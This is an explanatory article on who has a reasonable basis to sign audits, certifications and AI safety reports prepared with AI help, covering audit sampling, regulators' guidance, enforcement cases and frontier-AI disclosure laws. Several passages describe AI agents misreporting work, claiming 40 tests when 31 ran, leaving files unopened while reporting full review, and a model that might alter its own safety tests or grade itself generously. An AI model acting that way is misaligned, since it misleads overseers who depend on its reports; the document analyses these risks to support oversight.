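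The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, consulted 243 people at roundtables on technology. Participants broadly agreed that the board's existing quality standards were a strong foundation, according to the CAQ's *Public Policy and Technical Alert February 2026* (2026). But they wanted help applying them consistently, the IAASB (2026) reported.

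These bodies' requirements fit a sensible order, though none of them sets out a single checklist for signing AI-prepared work. The signer would decide what the signature covers, find the AI's part in the work, get its records, test a sample, record the review, and then sign, qualify or refuse.

### Deciding what the signature covers

"The company's access controls are effective" is a claim about the company, and it needs more evidence than "All 40 access controls were tested", which is a claim about the work done. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives an example. An AI tool assesses each control separately and adds up the results, but nobody has told it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. Every assessment might be right and the overall verdict still too favourable if, for instance, all 40 access controls depend on one administrator's password.

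The signer needs a reasonable basis, meaning enough inquiry and evidence to support the statement. The PCAOB (2024) amended its standards to make auditors who analyse data with software less likely to sign without that basis. The amendments cover fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so the first audit under them for a company that reports by calendar year is the 2026 audit, which the auditor will sign in early 2027.

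It helps to write down what the document should contain before reading the AI's draft, because someone who starts with the draft can check everything in it and still not notice what is missing. The FRC suggests something similar for an AI-written list of audit risks, where the reviewer may identify risks independently and compare the two lists.

### Finding the AI's part in the work

An AI may contribute to several parts of a document. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists uses such as matching supporting documents to samples, checking the arithmetic in financial statements and summarising meetings. A mistake in a summary may do no harm if the auditor reads the minutes anyway, but a wrongly matched invoice can become the evidence for a figure in the accounts.

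*When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify* (Sampath, 2026), an article for compliance officers, draws a similar line for company accounts, between AI that summarises papers for the board and AI that proposes entries in the company's books. Those entries become part of what the finance chief certifies. Before his clients set up such a system, Shreyas Sampath, a manager in the finance practice of a Big Four consulting firm, asks for a diagram that shows every point where software makes a decision.

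In the access-control audit, the agent might have compiled the list of controls, chosen a test for each, run the tests, judged the results and written the total. If it took the list from an old document and missed three newer controls, every later step could be correct and the report would still cover only 40 of the 43 controls. The FRC warns that small errors can grow as one part of a system passes its output to the next.

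Under the international standard ISA 220 (Revised), the partner who leads an audit is responsible for its overall quality and must judge whether the team's resources, including its software, are suitable. To judge the software, the partner needs to know which program did which work.

### Getting the records

For each part the AI produced, the signer needs the instructions and data the AI received, the model version and the transcript. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) has a similar list for the audit file, including the version of the tool and model, any changes the team made to its settings, the prompts and data they entered, their reasons for considering the tool suitable, and evidence that the firm had approved it.

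Audit firms that buy tools from a vendor may not get full information about them. The FRC accepts that a firm usually can't see the data used to train a language model. It doesn't rule out using the model for that reason, but the firm may have to test the output more heavily.

The signer should also ask who could have altered the records. Companies often give auditors electronic copies of outside documents, such as bank statements. Under a new paragraph in the PCAOB's evidence standard (PCAOB, 2025), the auditor must find out where such information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and must do some testing. The paragraph was written for outside documents, but the same precautions make sense for a transcript supplied by the vendor whose work it records.

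Some tools also display the model's reasoning, which the FRC suggests can help users interpret an output. But a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, so the commands it ran and their results are better evidence for checking claims about its work. If there are no commands to check, someone has to redo the work or remove it from the document.

### Testing a sample

Suppose an agent has sorted 10,000 payments into accounting categories. Checking them all would defeat the purpose, so the signer draws some at random. If a share *p* of the payments is in the wrong category, the chance that *n* random draws all turn out correct is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong, the signer needs a sample large enough that a batch with 5% errors would pass at most 5% of the time:

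0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The signer therefore has to check 59 payments and find no errors. By the same calculation, supporting a claim that fewer than 1% are wrong requires checking 299 payments and finding no errors, which takes about 30 hours at six minutes each. A plan that allows for one error needs a larger sample from the start.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Items to check, no errors allowed | Time at six minutes each | Items to check, one error allowed | Time at six minutes each |
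|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 hours | 46 | 4.6 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 5.9 hours | 93 | 9.3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 29.9 hours | 473 | 47.3 hours |

The signer has to decide how many payments to check before checking any. Someone who finds one error in 59 payments may be tempted to check another 34 and treat the sample as if it had been planned at 93. A signer who always did this would pass a batch with 5% errors about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

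The 95% is the probability that the test catches a bad batch, not the probability that a batch that passes is good, which also depends on the agent's record. If nine in ten of an agent's batches had a 5% error rate and the rest had no errors, about 30% of the batches that passed the 59-item test would be bad.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only half would have to check 119 payments to rule out a 5% error rate. The FRC wants reviewers to have the expertise to spot errors and to know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That expertise may become scarcer if AI does the work that junior auditors used to learn from. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, warned in late 2025 that AI could erode core qualities of an effective auditor, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Officials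 Flag Opportunities and Risks as AI and Private Equity Expand*.

Sampling works badly for the claim that the agent tested all 40 controls. The signer would have to check 31 of them to rule out a 5% error rate, and all 40 to confirm the claim, which would take four hours. The signer should start from the client's own list of controls, because a list taken from the agent's report would leave out any the agent had overlooked.

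Neither regulator prescribes these sample sizes. The FRC leaves the extent of the review to professional judgement, and the PCAOB's sampling standard allows both statistical and non-statistical methods. Auditors often choose the riskiest items deliberately. In one of the FRC's examples, an AI tool gives every sales contract a risk score and the auditor tests the contracts above a threshold. That may be a good way to find problems, but the formula doesn't apply because the contracts aren't chosen at random. The auditor could also test 59 randomly chosen contracts from below the threshold to see whether the tool had missed many risky ones.

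### Recording the review

Six months after the signing, somebody may ask what the signer did to check the work. A useful record would state how the reviewer drew the sample, which items it included, what the reviewer compared each one with, what errors turned up and what happened to them. Under the PCAOB's documentation standard, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand the work from the file, and the firm must keep the file for seven years.

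The FRC wants auditors to keep records about an AI in proportion to how much depends on it. If an auditor uses a language model for research and then checks every result against the cited source, the file can contain less about the model, because the evidence comes from the sources. The FRC warns that too much paperwork takes time away from the audit.

The reviewer of the access-control report could initial each control's entry in the kind of certificate Jülich proposed. It would be hard to initial the entry for control 37 without noticing that it had no test command.

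### Signing, qualifying or refusing

Financial auditors have standard ways to report a problem they can't resolve. They can issue a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a named problem, or a disclaimer of opinion, which states that they couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion.

A finance chief can't qualify a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, so if part of the annual report rests on AI work that nobody can support, somebody has to fix that part before they can sign. This is a good reason to review the AI work weeks before the filing deadline.

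### When review costs more than the AI saved

If the agent saves one minute on each of 10,000 payments, it saves about 167 hours, so a 30-hour check is well worth doing. With only 1,000 payments, it saves about 17 hours. The smaller batch lets the signer check slightly fewer items, but ruling out a 1% error rate still means checking 258 of them, which takes about 26 hours, so the work would have taken the firm less time by hand.

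The FRC handles this burden in two ways in its worked examples. In one, a language model summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. The tool may save little or no reading time, but it can point the auditor to important passages and perhaps to something a human reader would have missed. The hypothetical firm considered building a more complex system that would make the reading unnecessary, but decided it couldn't count on current models to be consistent enough.

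In the contract example, the firm tests the tool centrally on many kinds of contract before any audit team uses it, instead of having someone review each verdict. If the testing takes 300 hours and 200 audits use the tool, that works out to only 1.5 hours per audit. Central testing can replace individual review only if the contracts in each audit resemble the ones tested and the model hasn't changed since, which is why the FRC suggests that firms test again after significant updates.

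The contract tool also refers a decision to a human when the model isn't confident. This helps when the model can detect its own uncertainty, but it would have missed many of the files that agents in OverclaimBench left unopened while reporting a full review.

A firm that can't afford the review can honestly make a weaker claim, have ordinary software check whatever it can, or go back to doing the work by hand. Claiming an error rate below 5% instead of 1%, for example, cuts the checking from 30 hours to six. Keeping the strong claim without the review would be dishonest, though it has no consequences until someone finds an error. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that internal auditors often discover AI errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

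### Whether a finance chief still has a reasonable basis

Sampath argues that a finance chief's reasonable basis for signing "quietly erodes" when a model produces the numbers. That basis used to come from a chain of people who could each explain their judgement. A controller, the head of a company's accounting staff, can explain an estimate to an auditor or testify about it under oath, but a language model can't take responsibility for a number in that way. The finance chief signs despite that gap. If the auditor asks who monitors the model, the finance department may name the IT department, which in turn names the vendor.

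Sampath describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every rule on size and type but were based on wrong data. The control was, in his words, "confirming the rule rather than the data". As a result, the company paid some vendors too much and others too little, and the errors entered the ledger from which it prepares its accounts.

But a system of fixed rules can also fail in this way. Finance chiefs of large companies have long certified figures that software compiled from millions of transactions, relying on the controls that section 302 requires them to evaluate. A finance chief who knows how often the model errs, who reviews its output, and how exceptions are handled may have a better basis for certifying than one who relies on a clerk nobody has tested.

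The FRC's contract example supports this reply. Although the guidance is for auditors rather than finance chiefs, it shows how a signer can have justified confidence in AI output without inspecting every item. Sampath largely accepts this, since he proposes building the basis for that confidence into the controls before the model goes into use. He wants the finance department to set the thresholds and specify what a reviewer must see and keep for every AI-assisted figure.

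His argument is strongest for estimates. Anyone can recompute a total, so it doesn't matter much whether a model or a clerk produced it. An estimate of how many customers won't pay their bills depends on reasons, such as a view about the economy, and the auditor will want to discuss them. If a model proposed the figure, someone in the finance department has to examine the reasons and be willing to defend them. Otherwise the finance chief can describe the process but can't name anyone who thinks the estimate is right.

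### Drug records that nobody reviewed

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drug products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected it in October 2025 and sent the owner a warning letter in April 2026. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records, and had not reviewed them properly.

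The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. According to the FDA, the company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because its AI agent never told it so. The FDA treated this as overreliance on AI and didn't accept it as an excuse. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for this work.

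AI was only one of Purolea's problems, and better documents wouldn't have fixed the others. The inspectors also saw insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

Purolea could have checked every sentence the agent wrote and found each one accurate without learning that the agent had left out the validation requirement. Checking 299 random items from the records wouldn't have revealed the omission either. To find it, someone had to compare the records with the regulations.

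According to the same letter, Purolea had accepted its suppliers' certificates of ingredient test results without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. FDA rules allow a manufacturer to use such certificates if it confirms the ingredient's identity itself and periodically validates the supplier's results. A company could treat an AI agent's reports in the same way, with a small check on every report and a thorough one at regular intervals.

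### Invented sources in a government report

In 2025 the Australian arm of the accounting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the country's employment department on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000). Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that the team had used a generative AI model, and it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

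The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but either the recommendations lost some of their support when Deloitte removed the invented sources, or those sources had only made the report look better researched than it was. A signer has to know which findings depend on which sources.

Germer (2026) argues in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* that failures at large firms, such as Deloitte's, support concerns about using AI in audits. But the Deloitte report wasn't an audit of accounts, and its errors were the kind a person can find by looking up each reference. It is better evidence that Deloitte's review failed than that no review could have worked. The sanction, a refund, fell on the firm whose name was on the report.

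### Invented citations in court

Courts have dealt with this problem far more often. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by late 2025 and passed 1,000 in 2026. The total includes decisions that imposed no fine, and many of the cases involve people who represented themselves.

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal claims are warranted, based on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom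 the court had appointed to handle the dispute, wrote that the citations had nearly persuaded him. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

Checking all 27 citations at six minutes each would have taken less than three hours. The colleagues probably assumed that the first lawyer had checked them. A firm can prevent this by recording who checked each citation, so that the next person can see which ones are unchecked.

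In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it, then signed and filed the result as his own without reading it through.

Other judges doubt that fines are enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them. One had added false citations from ChatGPT, and the other two hadn't checked the citations in filings that bore their names. Losing a client and a reputation may deter a partner at a large firm more than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

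Invented citations come to light because opponents and judges can look them up. A bank that reads the access-control report cannot check control 37 against the test logs, because they are not public. The court cases therefore probably show only a small part of the errors in signed documents that AI helped to write.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American startup that helps companies obtain security reports, especially SOC 2s. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, and the company shows the report to customers. The Type II version covers how well certain controls worked over a set period, so it closely resembles the report on the 40 access controls.

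In March 2026 an anonymous customer who had shared information with others accused Delve of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. The audit firms allegedly then signed without doing real tests.

The accusers relied partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. Nearly identical text appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

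Delve denies the allegations. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations were still unproven in May 2026, as Chio (2026) stressed in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that assesses vendor risk, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2.

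The shared wording is limited evidence of misconduct, because audit opinions are supposed to follow a standard form and Sarbanes-Oxley certifications are identical by law. The missing word suggests the reports came from one template, but an honest auditor can use a badly edited template. It would be much more serious if someone wrote the conclusions before the tests, as DeepDelver alleges. The auditors' working papers could settle that, because they should show who tested each control, when, and with what result.

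Delve advertised AI agents, but DeepDelver describes a product with hardly any AI in it and many forms that customers could accept with a click. If that is right, the case shows how signing by humans can fail. The accounting firms that signed the reports had professional duties and could lose their licences, yet if the allegations are true, their signatures were not reliable evidence about the controls. The same could happen with reports that an AI wrote, and requiring a human signature wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

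Price may be part of the explanation. DeepDelver reports that Delve first offered a price of $15,000, then dropped it to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The $6,000 was to cover a SOC 2 report, a second certification and a 200-hour test in which specialists try to break into the company's systems. Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. Accountants had already warned that the push for "fast and easy" SOC reports in high volumes could reduce their quality and objectivity, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

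IANS, a security research firm, recommends that companies pick five to ten of their controls at random and confirm that the evidence exists. This works well for detecting widespread fabrication. If half the evidence were fake and a reviewer could recognise it, checking five controls would reveal at least one fake 97% of the time. Occasional errors are easier to miss. If 5% of the controls had errors, a sample of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time. IANS also suggests asking the auditor to confirm in writing that it designed and ran its own tests, which gives the company a statement for which it can hold the auditor responsible.

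### Assessments by a team of AI agents

Under the profession's global standards, internal audit departments must also undergo an external quality assessment by an independent assessor at least once every five years. The assessor is normally a named person with a reputation. Kent County Council in England, for example, named its assessor as John Chesshire of JC Training Limited and recorded that he had the necessary qualifications and experience.

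In September 2026 Cherry Hill Advisory, an audit advisory firm in New Jersey, began offering external quality assessments (EQAs) with a team "composed primarily of AI agents", according to *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026). In July it had announced a wider set of AI services, with 19 agents covering an audit from planning to organising the evidence. The firm said then that experienced practitioners lead every engagement and that clients "engage the firm, not the technology" (Cherry Hill Advisory, 2026).

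The July announcement doesn't specify who signs the resulting reports. Under the arrangement it describes, the firm is the natural party to answer for them, since it sells the service, runs the agents and has the contract with the client. The global standards also require at least one member of an assessment team to be a Certified Internal Auditor, a qualification for people, so the team can't consist of AI agents alone.

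A certified person on the team may still have done little of the work. If the agents read the files, interview notes and past reports, and the practitioner reads only their summary, the practitioner is in the same position as the reviewer who sees "all 40" without the transcript. Before buying an assessment, an audit department could ask who will sign it, how many of the agents' findings that person will trace to the evidence, and whether the department will receive the agents' records with the report.

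## Attesting to AI safety when AI helped with the report

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish reports about AI that AI helped to prepare. Suppose a developer reports that it ran 40 tests of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but an AI agent ran only 31 and wrote that there were 40. California and the European Union already regulate such statements, New York's rules take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

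### What developers must state, and to whom

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed type. The listed types include a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far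 outside evaluators took part. It can put this summary in a system card, the long document developers usually publish with a new model.

Normally every three months, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. The public has no right to see these summaries, so only the state can challenge them.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances".

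That exception applies only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. If nobody at the company knew that the agent had skipped nine tests, the company stated the figure of 40 in good faith. But a developer that knows its agents often overclaim would struggle to show that it was reasonable to publish their count without checking the log. The exception therefore works much like the requirement that a signer have a reasonable basis.

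The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before they passed the bill.

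New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. It originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A later amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

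The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans false statements in almost the same words as California's law. It adds a fine of $1,000 for each day that a large developer leaves false information uncorrected in a disclosure statement it files with the state. But the statement only has to give the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the daily fine would apply to a wrong address but not to a wrong count of weapons tests.

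### The European report

The European Union's AI Act sets the legal duties for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet them. A developer that signs the code promises to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer normally has to provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office sees it without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

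The report must justify the developer's view that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. If something seriously undermines the justification, the developer has to update the report, much as an auditor has to correct a report that turns out to be wrong. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months.

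The code also requires the developer to describe how it scored each relevant test and how it has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A developer that let a model grade its own tests should therefore disclose this to the AI Office.

For each relevant test, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples can show what a test looked like but are too few to check the grading. If an automatic grader got 10% of its verdicts wrong, five random samples would include no wrong verdict 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong verdict.

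The AI Act sets the fines, so they don't depend on whether a developer signed the code. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules intentionally or negligently, or that answers a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

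| Rules | False statements they cover | Who signs | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | "Materially false or misleading" ones about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework | No named person | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same | No named person | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, with audits from January 2028 | The same | The lead auditor signs the audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
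| EU, enforceable since August 2026 | "Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request, besides breaches of the Act | No named person | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### No officer has to sign

California once considered a certification much like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An April 2024 version of an earlier bill, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, with the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

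Under the laws that passed, the developer makes the statement as a company. It has the money to pay a fine, but no particular executive has to read the assessment and decide whether to sign it. An officer who could be charged with perjury would have a strong reason to ask who ran the 40 tests. Without a signer, the safety team can assume that the evaluation team checked the count, and the evaluation team can assume that the agent did.

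The EU code partly fills this gap by having developers assign responsibility for risk at each level of the company. One way to comply is to put an executive who doesn't run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. The EU's AI Office would then know whom to question, though that executive would not have certified anything. New York's new AI office could also go further than the statute, because it has the power to consider additional reporting requirements.

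The American fines are small for companies of this size. A large developer has revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of one year's revenue. If someone catches one false statement in ten, the expected fine for each is $100,000, which outweighs only gains smaller than that. The European maximum grows with the company, and at a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million.

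Private parties also cannot sue under the New York law. A hospital that bought a model because of a false safety report would have to rely on its contract or on the law of misrepresentation. If the developer is a listed company, its shareholders may have a claim under the securities laws.

### Where AI does the work in safety reports

For some time, developers have used language models to grade safety tests because a large test produces more text than people can read. For its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used models to judge whether answers broke its content rules, and one to monitor GPT-5's written reasoning for deception. After follow-up checks, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive and that it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. Publishing both estimates let readers judge the monitor's reliability as well as its results.

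xAI's model cards give scores on the honesty test MASK, which also relies on a language model to interpret the answers. A reader who sees only the score won't learn how often that model's verdicts differ from those of human labellers.

AI also runs tests. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audits, one model invents a situation and plays the people and tools in it, the model under test responds, and another model scores the transcript. Anthropic's staff then interpret the results.

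In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer doesn't want) could use such work to influence how the company measured it.

Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate problem than sabotage. Anthropic has reported "false completion claims" by its models, and a case where a model passed on its subagents' claims without verifying them. In a weapons assessment, a subagent might run 31 tests and report 40. If the main agent repeated the figure and an employee copied it into the system card, the company would publish a false statement that nobody intended. OverclaimBench found similar behavior in agents from several developers.

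### When a model assesses itself

In the access-control audit, the agent had no stake in whether the controls worked. A model that helps to assess its own safety is closer to an accountant who audits her own books. Its help does little harm if it is trustworthy. But the assessment matters most when the model has dangerous goals and is capable enough to hide them, and such a model may alter a test, grade itself generously or leave a bad result out of the summary. The developer would therefore expect to see a clean report whether or not the model was trustworthy.

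Using a different model as the grader removes the direct conflict of interest, but the two models may still share blind spots. Models from one developer often learn from the same data and similar feedback. If that training rewarded confident claims that work was finished, the model under test may make such claims and the grader may accept them, even if neither is trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the flaws in a safety assessment. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of the flaws (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same flaws, both will miss 30%, and the second review will raise confidence in the assessment without catching anything new. A developer that reports "two models reviewed the assessment" should also report how often the models miss the same flaws.

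Using another company's model may help, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that models from different companies can apply different standards when judging AI-written papers. But these models are also trained on much of the same public text, so they will still make some of the same errors.

The EU code suggests separating the executive who monitors risk from those who build products, and a similar separation could apply to models. A developer could bar the model under test from editing the test software, choosing which results to report, or grading its own answers. The developer could still let the model do work that ordinary software can check, such as formatting a table of results.

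### Whether AI can judge safety research

Deciding whether the tests in a log were the right ones takes judgement, unlike counting them, and current models have done poorly at a related task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

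Random guessing would score 50%, so the best model did only slightly better than chance. If each of the 92 pairs counted once, the model got about 55 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The human figure shows that people disagree about what good safety research looks like, which limits how well any reviewer could score.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These results suggest that progress in mathematics and programming hasn't brought comparable progress in this kind of judgement. They don't prove that models have become worse, because with so few pairs a guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%.

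Asking several copies of a model to vote is unlikely to solve this. If nine reviewers were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 73% of the time, which would nearly match the human estimate. Nine copies of one model would tend to make the same errors, so their majority might still be right only about 60% of the time.

Unlike a research proposal, a finished safety report contains results and often a log. An AI might be better at spotting a conclusion that contradicts a table than at choosing between proposals. But a report can be consistent throughout and still omit the most dangerous use of the system it assesses. Until there is better evidence, a developer has weak grounds for citing an AI's approval as a reason to trust its safety report.

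### What AI adds to a safety assessment

Despite these problems, excluding AI would make many assessments worse. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 5,000, and its developer has 10,000 test conversations. At six minutes each, a person would need 1,000 hours to read them all. In 30 hours, that person could read 300, and the chance that any of them showed the behavior would be about 6%.

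An AI grader can read all 10,000. Even if it recognised the behavior only half the time, it would flag at least one case about 63% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.5 ÷ 5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

People could then spend their 30 hours on the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. This works as long as the grader can sometimes recognise the behavior. If the grader never does because it shares a blind spot with the model, reading another million conversations won't help. Developers can look for such blind spots by planting conversations that people wrote to show the behavior.

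The people AI replaces aren't neutral either. Employees may own shares in the developer, want to meet a release date, or hesitate to contradict a manager who wants good news. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access to the next model. An AI grader has no shares or career to protect, and it will apply the same instructions to the last transcript as to the first. But its developer wrote those instructions and can change the grader until the results look better.

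Employees can also report their employer, which a grader usually can't do. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose that the company has broken the law or poses a serious danger. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. If AI takes over most of the testing, fewer employees will know enough to use these protections. A developer can partly prevent this by having employees read the raw results as well as the AI's summary.

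### The audits Illinois will require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act largely copies the California and New York laws, including the ban on false statements. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks and reporting.

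The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee must not depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the auditor's method and list the people who took part. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it must also carry the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. This requirement is closer to a personal attestation than anything in the other laws.

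The signature covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. A developer writes its own framework. If the framework requires only ten weapons tests and the developer runs all ten, the auditor can truthfully certify compliance, even if 40 were necessary.

The law also does little to penalize a careless auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May text with the same audit terms, penalizes large developers for false statements and missing audits. An auditor who signs a careless report would face only whatever contract law, negligence law or a professional body could impose.

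The auditor may also have difficulty defending the report later. The auditor can see all the materials the audit reasonably requires, but the developer may forbid notes and copies and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. There are good reasons to protect secrets about weapons and model security, but these restrictions may leave the auditor with no working papers if someone questions the audit six months later. The developer could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor saw, along with its hash, so that neither side could later change the evidence.

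The developer must publish the audit report but can first remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It also sends the state this redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The EU's AI Office gets an almost unredacted report but no auditor's certificate of this kind.

The independence rule doesn't stop an auditor from using AI, including the developer's own model. An auditor who used that model to read 5,000 internal documents would have no financial interest in the developer but would depend on its product to find its mistakes. The report has to explain the method, so readers should at least be able to find out which model the auditor used.

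### Whether there is anyone to do the audits

The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (reprinted by Bramwell, 2026) objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Latham & Watkins says qualified firms may be scarce because financial auditors may know little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law demands. The firm suggests that companies that do cybersecurity audits or SOC 2 examinations could acquire the missing expertise by 2028.

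A shortage of people is easier to fix, because an accounting firm can hire safety researchers, and the law allows for this by counting experience in employing or contracting with such experts. Standards may take longer to develop. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have developed theirs over many decades, and a court can compare an auditor's work with them. Auditors of frontier models have no comparable rules for how many transcripts to read or how to test an AI grader. An auditor could sign after a thin review, and a critic would struggle to show that the review fell below the profession's standard.

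Two other proposals would help build an auditing profession. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Auditors would then have a licence to lose. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of such organisations would work.

### A certification from accountants and an underwriter

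In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that developed SOC 2, announced a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sets standards for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

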